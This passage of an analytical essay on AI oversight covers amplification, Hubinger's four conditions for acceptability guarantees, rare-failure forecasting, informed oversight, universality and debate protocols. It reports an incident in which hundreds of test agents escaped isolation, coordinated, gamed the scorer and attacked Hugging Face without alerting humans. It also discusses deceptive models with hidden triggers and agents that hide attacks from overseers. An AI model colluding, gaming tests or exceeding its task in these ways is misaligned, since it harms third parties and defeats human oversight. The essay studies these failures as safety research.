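The other way the system could become unacceptable involves no decision by anyone. Copies pass messages, methods and advice to each other, and some of these get passed on more than others. For example, a note might recommend a way of handling difficult questions and also encourage copies to share it. If copies keep sharing the note, it will become common whether or not the method is any good. Over enough messages, this selection could favour patterns that are effective at getting copies to pass them on. Such a pattern might in effect be an agent with its own aims, produced by copies who each meant well. The concern applies even to HCH, the idealised limit in which every participant is a person with good intentions.

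Christiano thought that applying voting and meta-execution to whole groups could probably deal with such patterns, but he said the subject was confusing and the tools to analyse it were missing. It's hard to say how large a group would have to be before these patterns mattered. Arguments about HCH tend to involve unlimited copies, while Amp(M) in an early round might have ten.

### Seven hundred agents and one refusal

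An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence about large groups of agents. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, on tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI, and they published their report as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

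Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. Many knew that it was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical. The investigators had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It found that 97 wanted information about how the test was scored, or access to the scorer. It also found that 25 joined partly because another agent had given them an assignment, and 21 partly because they wanted to help their peers. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

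Objections were rare. The investigators describe one agent that decided the activity was malicious and refused to take part. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but otherwise continued. A third objected when a colleague proposed emailing a real researcher through a stolen account, and the colleague dropped the idea. The agents had developed a custom of announcing plans so that others could veto them, though one allowed only about 40 seconds for replies. A search of all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered telling a human, but none did.

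Wijk and colleagues checked only a sample of the transcripts for ethical hesitation, so they may have missed other refusals. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the ExploitGym experiments, and the researchers acknowledged that they would have had trouble telling if it had misled them.

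The incident is evidence against the hope that some copies will restrain the rest. Agents with different tasks, and in some cases different underlying models, came to much the same conclusion, and they treated the presence of others doing the same thing as a reason to carry on. But the incident isn't a direct test of whether acceptable copies form an acceptable group. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of these agents impossible tasks, and they were looking for ways to cheat before they met each other. They also worked for days with powerful tools and no person directing them, whereas a copy in Amp(M) answers a sub-question and stops.

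If Amp(M) decides by majority vote among five independent copies, and each has a 90% chance of favouring an attack, the majority will favour it 99% of the time. Letting any one copy block an irreversible action works better, because at least one of the five would object 41% of the time. If good copies wrongly object to 1% of harmless actions, this rule would block only about 5% of them. But 41% is far below what a guarantee requires, and it assumes that the copies decide independently. Most of the agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face had already seen what the others were doing.

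## Four conditions for a strong acceptability guarantee

Even if the recursion problem is solved, so that every copy in Amp(M) honestly tries to help, Amp(M) can still approve a dangerous model because it misjudges what the model will do. Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* splits this oversight problem into four conditions, which concern calibration, evidence, search and verifiability. P_M is again Amp(M) answering questions about probability, and ε is the largest risk that developers will accept over a whole deployment.

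1. Calibration: if P_M puts the probability that M behaves unacceptably in deployment below ε, the real probability is below ε.
2. Evidence: if a model's probability of behaving unacceptably is above ε, some pseudo-input would convince P_M of this.
3. Search: the adversary can find that pseudo-input without great difficulty.
4. Verifiability: there is a model, not too hard to find, that P_M can confidently place below ε.

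### How the conditions combine

If ε = 0.1% and a coding model's real risk is 2%, the evidence condition ensures that some description, perhaps "a request that mentions nobody will review the code", would lead P_M to rate the risk above 0.1%. The search condition ensures that the adversary finds that description. The penalty is then high, so training moves away from this model. The verifiability condition ensures that training can reach a model that P_M would approve. When P_M approves a model, the calibration condition ensures that the approval is correct.

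Calibration and verifiability are each easy to meet alone, but it is difficult to build one overseer that meets both. Rejecting every model satisfies calibration, since the overseer never approves a bad one, while approving every model satisfies verifiability, since the overseer can easily find one to approve.

The evidence and search conditions matter less than they seem to, because the adversary may use the description "an input on which M behaves unacceptably". The penalty is then P_M's direct estimate of how likely M is to misbehave in deployment, as it would be with the description "any input at all".

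Suppose that P_M is calibrated on the direct question and that M's real risk is above ε. P_M's answer must then be at least ε, because if it were lower, calibration would put the real risk below ε too. The description has therefore exposed the model, as the evidence condition requires. The search condition also holds, since the adversary can write the same sentence about every model without studying any of them. That leaves only calibration and verifiability to establish.

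Besides raising cases that P_M might miss, an adversary can expose inconsistencies in P_M's answers. Suppose P_M estimates the overall risk at 0.05%. The adversary then asks about requests that mention a missing review. P_M gives a 100% chance that such requests will arrive and a 2% chance that M will misbehave on one of them. The overall risk can't be smaller than the risk from one kind of request, so at least one answer must be wrong. The developers go by the higher risk estimate and reject the model. Hubinger adds that Amp(M) might split the direct question in this way without a separate adversary. In either case, the method fails if P_M's risk estimates for the specific questions are also too low.

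### Calibration about inputs that nobody can sample

To meet the calibration condition, P_M has to identify what counts as unacceptable and predict whether M will do it. Hubinger assumes that acceptability is a clear enough line for a model to learn, but M may learn it too. In one of his hard cases, M contains its own copy of the overseer's standard. M might use this copy to behave well, or to find harmful actions that the overseer would wrongly accept. In the second case, even a rare error in the standard could be harmful, because M would search for it. Hubinger thinks it would help the overseer to see M's training history, which could show how M acquired the copy.

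Another hard case is a model that does some learning or searching of its own, because even if M is honest, a policy it finds by searching may not be. An accurate forecast for M therefore has to cover whatever M builds.

P_M also has to reflect what deployment will be like. But Amp(M) consists largely of copies of M, so teaching Amp(M) how deployment differs from training may also teach M when to defect. Hubinger replies that P_M can be quite uncertain about how likely most descriptions are to come up. It only has to be certain enough that evidence about M can lower the estimate.

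That allowance is generous unless ε is small. Suppose P_M assigns a 5% probability to somebody publishing the factors of RSA-2048 during the deployment. P_M can't approve M at ε = 0.1% unless it assigns at least a 98% probability to M behaving acceptably if it sees them.

Nobody can test M on those factors, so P_M has to predict M's reaction some other way. Hubinger offers two reasons for hope. First, a condition that M knows nothing about and can't test for shouldn't affect M's behavior, so P_M can ignore it. Second, Amp(M) is built from M, so it should know about any condition that M knows about.

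This removes a huge number of irrelevant descriptions, but it doesn't help with a model that would become deceptive only after learning or thinking more. Such a model has no trigger yet for Amp(M) to detect. Hubinger warns that other AI systems might search for situations that would make such a model deceptive.

### Forecasting failures from the riskiest queries

Several groups have tested the narrower skill of estimating a failure rate too low to observe. A clean training record helps little at these rates, because by the earlier formula, m/(m + n + 1), reaching ε = 0.1% takes about a thousand clean training steps for every step of deployment.

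Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more out of each test by measuring the *probability* that a query produces a harmful answer, instead of recording whether it did so once. They then use the riskiest queries in a small test to predict the riskiest query in a much larger deployment. Let Q(n) be the level of risk that one query in n reaches. They assume that, for large n,

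−log Q(n) = c · n⁻ᵏ,

and fit the constants c and k to the ten riskiest queries in the test.

For example, suppose one query in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of producing the harmful answer and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. The left-hand side has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third, and should fall by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The predicted risk is then 4.6% for the worst query in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000.

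The researchers tried this on four Claude models with queries asking for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and the average error was a factor of 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

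A second experiment is closer to the concerns about M. The researchers gave a model thousands of different system prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. When no test prompt had made the model favour the bad answer, the forecast of that answer's highest probability in deployment was off by 14 percentage points on average. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended situations.

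These forecasts can help a developer decide how much more testing to do, but their errors are far too large to certify ε = 0.1%. The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same source, so even a perfect forecast would give only an average-case guarantee. It further assumes that risk rises smoothly from one query to the next. If M misbehaves only when given the factors of RSA-2048, its ten riskiest test queries provide no evidence about what it will do when given those factors.

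### Estimating one-in-a-billion events

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied rarer events in much smaller models, with one, two or four layers. The event was a harmless one, in which the model picks a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely next one. They ran the models on about four billion random inputs to learn the true probabilities, then tested how well methods that use less computation could estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

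One type of method, *importance sampling*, searches for inputs that produce the token and then corrects for how unlikely those inputs are. The other extrapolates from the model's internal states on ordinary inputs to estimate how often a state that produces the token would occur. The talk *Low probability estimation* gives the motivating example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. At the time of the talk, importance sampling worked better than extrapolation, and both worked better than random sampling.

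*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same models and inputs but found different results when comparing the methods. The search methods often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, so they estimated those tokens' probability as zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities before scoring them. Nobody would have those probabilities in a real deployment, as Parulekar and Liu object.

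Extrapolation's estimates never fell to zero, but they were too high, especially for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. It starts with many internal states, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes slightly altered copies of them and repeats the selection with a stricter threshold. If a tenth of the states are kept in each of nine rounds, the estimate is one in a billion. These estimates were centred closer to the truth but more scattered, and some were far too low.

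The best method depends on how bad each kind of error is. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method scored best on two of the three models and tied on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the extrapolation method scored best because its estimates were too high.

The calibration condition treats errors even more unevenly. An estimator that always overestimates risk satisfies it, while a single dangerous underestimate violates it. But an overseer that overestimates every risk will also reject good models, which makes the verifiability condition harder to meet.

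Harmful behaviour is much more complex than a single token. Parulekar and Liu describe work by Angell and colleagues (2026) that estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. The researchers alter the model's internal states to make harmful answers more common, then weight each answer to correct for the change. For example, if the change makes an answer a thousand times more likely, each occurrence counts as a thousandth. This method needs far fewer samples than sampling from the unaltered model until it fails, but someone still has to supply the prompt.

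### Estimates that never run the model

A method that needed no inputs could, in principle, handle inputs that nobody can produce. The Alignment Research Center aims for such a method in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026). An MLP is a simple network in which each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and applies a fixed function. The researchers track an approximate probability distribution through the layers and calculate the average output from the weights alone.

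For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the new method was more accurate than random sampling across a wide range of computing budgets. In some cases it matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation. It did especially well on rare events. A million random samples are nearly useless for estimating the probability of events much rarer than one in a million. With a similar amount of computation, the new method sometimes estimated the probability of a one-in-100-million event to within 30%.

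All of these networks were untrained, with random weights. The method starts by approximating the activity in each layer with a bell curve, then tracks small departures from it. Training can make other, more complicated departures important, and the researchers don't yet have a general way to find them. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* discusses progress on trained two-layer networks, but these networks are still tiny compared with M.

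The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a plan that closely resembles the calibration condition. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes building an estimator of how often a model causes a catastrophe, making the estimator robust against a model that exploits its errors, and training the model until the estimate is acceptably low. Christiano has returned to lead ARC and advance this research, which he calls "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

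Success would still leave part of Hubinger's problem open. ARC's 2024 work on tail risk assumed that developers have a detector with a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe and can find a useful model that never triggers it. The detector corresponds to knowing what counts as unacceptable. The useful model meets only half of the verifiability condition, because P_M must also be able to tell that the model is safe.

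### Rejecting what the overseer doesn't understand

Hubinger argues that the evidence condition can be met without anyone proving to P_M that a bad model is bad. P_M should remain unsure about every model until it understands the model well enough to know that it would have noticed a problem. A bad model then fails unless it can persuade P_M that it is safe.

If parts of M are unreadable, the adversary also has an easier job, because it only has to name a plausible failure that the readable parts don't rule out.

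Suppose that P_M initially assigns each of two models a 5% probability of having an aim that will lead it to behave unacceptably in deployment, and that nothing else can cause failure. P_M inspects both models and finds nothing wrong. The inspection would miss a bad aim half the time in the first model, which is opaque, and 1% of the time in the second, which is transparent. It never flags a model that has no bad aim.

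If q is the starting probability and β is the chance of missing a bad aim, the probability that a model is bad after a clean inspection is

qβ/(qβ + 1 − q).

This is 0.025/0.975, or 2.6%, for the opaque model and 0.0005/0.9505, or 0.05%, for the transparent one. With ε = 0.1%, P_M approves the transparent model and rejects the opaque one, even if no one has found a fault in it.

The result depends heavily on the 5% starting value of P_M. If P_M starts at 50%, even the transparent model fails, because to pass it would need an inspection that misses no more than about one bad aim in a thousand. If P_M starts at 0.05%, both models pass before anyone inspects them. So uncertainty leads to rejection only if the overseer considers bad models reasonably common, and researchers disagree about whether they are.

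Hubinger's calibration condition has to hold for each model that training might produce, not just on average. If one model in 2,000 is deceptive, an overseer that gives every model a 0.05% starting probability of being deceptive is well calibrated in the ordinary sense, yet it approves the deceptive one.

β is also a fragile number. A deceptive model would try to look transparent, so β has to be the chance of missing an aim that M is actively hiding. Tools that find 99% of accidental faults may find a much smaller share of deliberately hidden ones.

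### Why approval is the hardest part

P_M must understand a model to approve it, so Hubinger considers verifiability the most critical of the four conditions. He thinks acceptable models should be fairly easy to find if acceptable behaviour interferes little with performance and is easy to recognise. But P_M will reject even an acceptable model that it can't understand.

A good model would presumably try to make itself understood, which would make it easier to inspect than an opponent, but it may not succeed. People can't explain how they recognise a face even when they want to, and M may be no better at explaining how it does some of its work.

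This strictness also rules out good models. About 97 of every 100 opaque models that pass the inspection above are safe, but P_M rejects them all. If only one training run in twenty produces a model that is transparent enough, developers have to pay for about twenty runs to get one they can use. If transparent models are also less capable, a competitor that skips the inspection will have a better product. Hubinger wanted a training process that is not much harder to run and can still reach any level of performance. Either a large increase in training expense or a large loss of capability would defeat that aim.

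### How anyone would know

Even if an overseer met all four conditions, its developers would need good reason to believe that it did. Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's research plan, raised this difficulty with Christiano in a discussion of worst-case guarantees. He found it plausible that an adversary with enough additional information could find every way a model might fail, but he thought it would be very hard to have a strong argument that it had found them all. Tools for looking inside a model seemed to him to add safety but not a guarantee, since they might not reveal every failure in a form that people understand.

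Shah had a further objection to *formal verification*, which tries to prove that no input can make a system fail. A proof requires an exact definition of failure, and nobody can write one for "unacceptable". Christiano had suggested using a slow but trusted model of the overseer as the definition. Shah replied that verification methods query the definition constantly, so a slow one would require a great deal of computation. He expected a worst-case guarantee to take orders of magnitude more queries than training, and he expected the gap to widen in more complex environments.

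Christiano replied that this isn't always so. The task may take nearly all of the model's capacity while the safety property is easy to satisfy, meaning that any model has a close neighbour with the property. Verification might then add little to the resources needed for training. Shah agreed that the extra resources weren't clearly an obstacle.

The reply answers the worry about cost better than the worry about knowledge. Researchers could measure the forecasting errors described above because they could run 90,000 queries or four billion inputs. They can't measure errors on a trigger that nobody can produce. Developers would have to infer from P_M's success on questions they can check that it is also reliable on those they can't, and a deceptive M has a strong incentive to be predictable on inputs that people can test.

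### If the conditions don't hold

Hubinger also considers three ways to make the overseer's task easier. One is the separately trained theorem prover mentioned earlier, which would act as the adversary by producing proofs of the form "if α is true, there is an input on which M behaves unacceptably". Developers would reward it for choosing assumptions that are likely according to P_M. A valid proof is convincing even if nobody trusts the prover. But the prover needs a formal definition of unacceptable behaviour, and its failure to find a proof doesn't show that M is safe. The prover mainly helps with the evidence and search conditions, which need the least help.

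The earlier proposal to use M only on inputs to which M would have assigned high probability in training gives at most an average-case guarantee. It makes calibration easier, because P_M no longer has to predict behaviour in strange situations. But people could not use M for unfamiliar problems, where they may most want help.

The remaining proposal is to train several models and act only on outputs that all of them endorse. One good model is then enough to block any unacceptable output, even if nobody knows which model is good. This reduces the need for a model that P_M can verify to a very high standard. Two opaque models from the example above each have a 2.6% chance of being bad after a clean inspection. If those chances are independent, the chance that both are bad is 0.07%, so the pair meets ε = 0.1% although neither model does alone.

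This approach requires computation to train a second model, and it loses every good output that the other model refuses to endorse. Its weak point is the assumption that the two models fail independently, as it was for copies voting inside Amp(M). Much of the uncertainty in P_M about an opaque model is about whether this kind of training produces bad aims at all. If it does, the second model probably has them too, and the risk for the pair could be as high as 2.6%.

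## Whether the amplified model knows what the model knows

Hubinger hopes that P_M will understand M well enough to approve it, mainly because Amp(M) contains copies of M. But Amp(M) learns from those copies only by asking them questions, and M may act on information that no question would elicit.

### Original art and a computer network

Christiano calls the general difficulty *informed oversight*. A judge can reward the right behaviour only by knowing everything relevant that the agent knows. One of his examples is an agent trained to create original art. Copying an obscure work may be easier for the agent than creating a new one. Even a judge with much better taste than the agent can't detect the copying without knowing the obscure work, and searching everything ever made may be impractical.

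In another example, an agent defends a computer network. The overseer can see every bit that crosses the network, but a person watching the bits learns almost nothing. If the overseer rewards the agent whenever no attack seems to have happened, the agent can earn the reward by stopping attacks or by hiding them.

jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, puts the condition formally. A weaker agent A produces an output y and receives a reward B(y) from a stronger agent B, who cares about the true value U(y). If B(y) is an *efficient* estimate of U(y) relative to A, meaning that A can't predict any error in it, then maximising B(y) amounts to maximising U(y). The art example fails this test however intelligent B is, because A knows that B will overrate the copy.

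Christiano thought that training a model purely to imitate its overseer's answers could be done without informed oversight. Inspecting the model for hidden aims would still require it.

### Actions that work for unknown reasons

Wei Dai asked why the overseer couldn't give a low score to any action it doesn't understand. M would then be no better than its overseer, but that seemed acceptable because the next round of amplification would produce a better overseer. Dai also suggested that M could attach an explanation to each action.

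Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that intelligent behaviour may depend heavily on such actions. Suppose M has learned from millions of records that an odd network setting prevents break-ins. An overseer that approves only what it can explain may take many rounds to approve the setting, and by then M will have found subtler methods that the overseer can't explain either. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Christiano gave the example of an AI that justifies its design for a particle accelerator with an argument nobody can follow. If people always refuse such designs, they permanently give up much of what the AI could do.

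Dai suggested that the overseer could accept the odd setting because it has worked, without knowing why. Christiano agreed that people can't do without this kind of reasoning, but said that it brings the danger back, because a setting that disables the attack detector would also have an excellent record. He also doubted that "only accept what you understand" is a clear rule, since every action has some consequences that the overseer understands and others that it doesn't.

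Rewarding M for explanations is a natural remedy, but it gives M an incentive to withhold any explanation that would lower its action's score. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders proposes that the overseer score the action before reading the explanation, and reward only explanations that give it new information. If M has a deceptive trick, it then earns the most by using the trick once and explaining it, because it is rewarded for both the action and the explanation. After that, the overseer recognises the trick and no longer rewards it.

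This works if M optimises only for its current reward. A deceptive model with later aims would have an incentive to save the trick for later use. Saunders also notes that M may be able to perform a trick long before it can explain it, and that some explanations may not help the overseer recognise similar tricks.

### What it means to know more

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to define what it means for an overseer to know enough. He compares a question-answering system A with a computation C. Here A is Amp(M), and C is M or the whole process that trained M.

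An observer can ask A what it believes. But C may lie or not answer questions at all, so Christiano considers every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to C. For example, an observer can assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its move what it must believe about the position. If a program outputs 1 for 113,327 and would have output 0 if that number weren't prime, an observer can say that the program knows the number is prime. A way of ascribing beliefs is reasonable if it doesn't do the hard computation itself, a condition Christiano admits is informal.

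Write 𝔼¹[X] for A's estimate of some quantity X, 𝔼²[X] for the estimate ascribed to C, and 𝔼[X] for an outside observer's estimate. From the observer's point of view, A *epistemically dominates* C under that ascription if

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ of the two sets of beliefs. (Nice roughly means simple to define and unaffected by tiny changes in the estimates.) In other words, whatever the observer learns about what A and C believe, the observer's best guess about X is still whatever they expect A to answer.

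A is *ascription universal* if it dominates every computation C under every reasonable ascription. No fixed system could do this, because there are always more sophisticated computations. Christiano therefore lets A's resources grow with C and writes the result as A[C]. He hoped that A[C] would need to be only slightly more powerful than C.

Dominance would solve informed oversight during training. Suppose the overseer rewards each action by its estimated value, and M chooses the action with the highest reward. The observer trusts the overseer's estimates even after hearing everything M believes, so the observer also expects M's choice to be the best available. The argument assumes that M chooses the most rewarded action, which a deceptive model may stop doing after training.

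### A program that is truthful for now

Suppose a program P reviews software and tells the truth in order to be trusted later. P declares 100 modules safe when nobody can check. Ten contain a backdoor, and P knows which ten.

Amp(P) gives every module a 90% chance of being safe, which is well calibrated because 90 of the 100 are safe. Let X be 1 for a safe module and 0 for an unsafe one. If the observer learns that P privately believes a particular module has a backdoor, the observer expects X to be 0 for that module, but Amp(P)'s estimate is still 0.9. The two sides of the equation differ, so Amp(P) doesn't dominate P. To dominate P, it would have to pick out the same ten modules that P does.

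P's record can't close the gap, because a program that always told the truth would have the same perfect record on checkable questions.

Christiano says a universal overseer can trust a method just because it works, as long as nothing else is going on inside it. If P is truthful only to win trust, that counts as something else, and the overseer has to know about it.

### Knowledge that M uses but can't state

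If M is honest, asking its copies recovers whatever M can put into words. M's other knowledge affects its outputs, but M can't state it. For example, a model trained on millions of intrusions may react to a certain rhythm in the traffic without being able to describe it. Asking more copies doesn't help, because none of them can describe it either. Christiano told Dai something similar, that training gives an agent many abilities and nothing ensures that an overseer who reasons explicitly about the same data will find everything the agent learned.

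The overseer needs only the facts that M relies on, not a full account of how M works. Christiano thought that linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks, even though fitting the line by hand would be much harder.

Even recovering the facts can be difficult. Suppose a program makes accurate predictions by simulating a room and the two people in it, atom by atom. The simulation contains information about what the people are doing, but only as positions of atoms. The overseer needs a *bridging hypothesis* that connects the atoms to the people. Christiano hoped that finding one wouldn't be much harder than finding the simulation.

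Christiano's hardest example is a program that predicts whether the stock market will rise by filling in a large table of numbers and reading off one entry. People can check that entry against the market. The other entries may also encode accurate beliefs, but the overseer has to work out what they refer to and whether to trust them. Christiano was tentatively optimistic, but called the discussion speculative and worried most about opaque methods that "just work".

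Some of the relevant knowledge may not be in M. In *nuances with ascription universality*, Hubinger imagines replacing a deceptive system with a table that lists its output for every input. The table does no reasoning, so an overseer that examines only how the table works would find no hidden belief, but the outputs are just as dangerous as the original system's. Hubinger thinks distillation could produce something similar if a powerful amplified system does the reasoning and M learns only the results. Amp(M) could then know everything M knows and still miss the danger. To prevent this, the overseer would have to dominate the whole training process, including any system that helped produce M.

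### Knowing more about M than M does

For the inspection, Amp(M) has to match M's knowledge only where it bears on whether M will behave unacceptably, which is less than universality requires. But the inspection also needs something that dominating M's beliefs doesn't provide.

In the earlier example, a model M misbehaves when it sees the factors of RSA-2048. M's weights contain this rule, but M may never have formed a belief about what it would do in that situation. An overseer that knows everything M believes could therefore be as unaware of the danger as M is. For the inspection to work, Amp(M) has to know more about M's workings than M does, even though most of Amp(M)'s intelligence comes from M.

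Amp(M) has some advantages over a single copy of M. It can spend longer on a question, have different copies examine different parts of M, study M's training history and use tools that read M's internals. These advantages come from extra time, data and tools, and don't follow from the argument that Amp(M) knows what M knows because it contains M.

Christiano warns that his definition becomes tricky when X depends on the behaviour of the systems being compared, and nearly every question in the inspection is about M's behaviour.

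Christiano's idealised question is whether the overseer would be universal if it could search perfectly for the best arguments. In the practical version, the overseer can use C as a hint, for instance by sharing M's weights or training alongside M. Amp(M) is a system of this kind. Christiano thought none of the practical designs he listed would plausibly be universal without an additional mechanism.

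### Luck and point of view

A less informed system can be right by luck. M might bet on a flaw in the overseer that Amp(M) considers absurd, and the flaw might exist. No definition can rule this out, so dominance requires only that the observer doesn't *expect* M to have an advantage. If M is plotting and Amp(M) can't tell, dominance holds only if the observer doesn't consider the plotting evidence that something bad will happen.

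Christiano considered this good enough because people worry about AI when they expect something bad to happen, and a method that removes the reason for expecting it addresses their original worry. But training selects one model out of many, and the selection may favour one whose lucky bet succeeds. He responded by applying the condition to the whole process, including the selection.

The definition also depends on who the observer is, because Amp(M) has to know every fact that the observer knows. One commenter pointed out that the equation fails for an observer who has just thought of a random number, because no overseer could know the number. Christiano's own example, a debate that he judges, may be universal from his point of view but not from that of anyone who knows something he doesn't. A developer's guarantee therefore may not convince a regulator who has different information.

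This is a particular problem for schemes that show each person only small pieces of the input, because they also remove some of what the person knows. Such a scheme can be universal only from the viewpoint of an observer who knows less. Another commenter asked why anyone should trust that viewpoint. Christiano replied that it would still be reassuring to learn that, if you knew little chemistry, you would expect an AI to be safe. He granted that a better definition wouldn't need such a roundabout statement.

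Hubinger instead defines a system as universal if its stated beliefs contain as much information as any other way of ascribing beliefs to it. *What is the connection between these two definitions of ascription universality?* points out that an automatic streetlight seems to meet this definition. When the lamp is on, it "believes" that it is dark outside, and it has no unstated beliefs. But a streetlight would be useless as an overseer. The same post suggests that Hubinger's definition describes the system being inspected, while Christiano's describes the inspector. M's honesty makes Amp(M)'s job easier but doesn't give Amp(M) any knowledge that M lacks.

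### A false step that nobody can find

An overseer that knows an argument is wrong may still be unable to find the error. Suppose a debater claims that RSA-2048 has no factor between 2 and its square root. This is false, because the number is known not to be prime. The debater splits the range into 1,000 parts and claims that each part contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, because only the smaller of the number's two prime factors lies in the range. An opponent who can challenge only one claim and has to guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false one.

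Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem. Beth Barnes described it in 2020, after dishonest debaters had arrived at such arguments in experiments. Amp(M) is vulnerable too, since it also splits questions into parts. Each of a thousand copies could correctly report that it found no problem in its part of M.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest theoretical answer so far, by changing what the honest opponent has to do. One debater, the *prover*, splits a claim into sub-claims, and the other, the *estimator*, gives each one a probability. The prover then picks one of these probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low. The two debate that sub-claim in the same way, and continue until they reach a question that a person can judge.

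In the RSA-2048 example, the estimator can give each of the 1,000 claims a 99.9% chance of being true. A prover who doesn't know where the factor is can't show that any of these probabilities is wrong. Together, the probabilities allow for one false claim, which is enough to defeat the argument, so the estimator wins without finding the false claim.

The theorem has two parts. First, an honest prover can always win if it can find a stable way to split the problem into sub-problems it can solve. Stable means that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims don't greatly affect whether the original claim is true. Second, an honest estimator with computing power comparable to the prover's can win on average against a dishonest prover, even if the argument is unstable and nobody can solve the sub-problems.

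An early version of the definition of stability used conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. The corrected version of July 2026 uses the separate probability of each sub-claim.

This protection also makes the protocol reject true claims when every practical argument for them is unstable. The proof covers only problems where both "yes" and "no" answers have proofs that someone could check with the help of human judgement. It models that judgement as an oracle that gives a fixed answer to each small question. The winning estimator also depends on the prover, because the proof builds the estimator's strategy only after fixing the prover's. An estimator that wins on average can still be wrong on a small fraction of questions.

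### A guarantee for every question, and its price

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes the last two limitations for the same class of problems. In its protocol, the opponent can win by showing that the prover's argument is too sensitive to errors in single sub-claims. Otherwise, the opponent picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

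Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers in a field support it, and the prover says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so the prover must be lying about at least one-sixth of the papers. All of these are on its list of supporting papers, so checking one paper from the list at random exposes a lie at least a quarter of the time. If the prover instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single lie could decide the matter, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol lets the opponent win by pointing out that a single lie could change the result.

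Li and colleagues use ρ, which they call *fractional block sensitivity*, to measure how hard such lies are to find. The opponent's chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρ in each round and at least 1/ρᵈ over d rounds, so a reliable result takes somewhat more than ρᵈ debates. With two-thirds support, ρ is 4, and about 4,700 five-round debates give a 99% chance of catching the lie. If each claim splits into 99 sub-claims, checking everything would take about 9.5 billion judgements.

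Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol works for each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on the same problem if it can only ask for human judgements and assumes nothing about their structure, so further progress will need assumptions about that structure.

According to *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026), any debate whose honest opponent is efficient can be converted into an argument with the same guarantees and only one prover.

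All these theorems concern the answer to a question, not what M does on unseen inputs. The question could be about M's future behaviour, but these protocols are poorly suited to claims of worst-case safety. Suppose the prover lists 1,000 kinds of input and claims that M behaves acceptably on each. One false claim makes the conclusion false, so ρ is 1,000, and the protocol is no more efficient than checking every case. The opponent can also win immediately by pointing out how sensitive the argument is, even if M is perfectly safe.

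A prover might do better with several kinds of evidence that M has no harmful aim, so that the conclusion could still hold if one of them is wrong. But people would then have to judge small claims about M's workings reliably, and the theorems assume that they can. An honest debater could also have other aims. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a debater can stay honest and within the rules while passing on information it shouldn't.

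### Getting M to report what it knows

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask instead how to get a model to reveal what it already knows, which doesn't require an overseer that could work it all out independently. In their example, a model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner chooses actions that lead to good-looking predictions. Some actions tamper with the cameras so that people look happy on the footage whatever is happening. The model may know about the tampering, because it needs that knowledge to predict the footage, but the footage doesn't show it. Rewarding the model for answers that people believe isn't enough, because a model that reports what happened and one that reports what a viewer would conclude from the footage give the same answers whenever the footage is accurate.

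This is a more direct target than universality, but it still covers only what M knows, and M may not know what it would do on seeing the factors of RSA-2048. The Alignment Research Center's later plan to estimate the rate of catastrophes from M's weights doesn't depend on M having a belief about this. The plan includes tools for identifying structure as training adds it to the weights and using it to improve the estimates.

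## How far the overseer can see inside the model

The hardest of the four conditions, finding a competitive model that Amp(M) can verify, depends on *transparency*, meaning how well an overseer can tell what is happening inside M. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger concludes that his scheme should mostly work if some method makes good models readable without making them much worse or much harder to find. If no such method exists, he thinks the scheme is unlikely to work.

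### What the overseer would have to read

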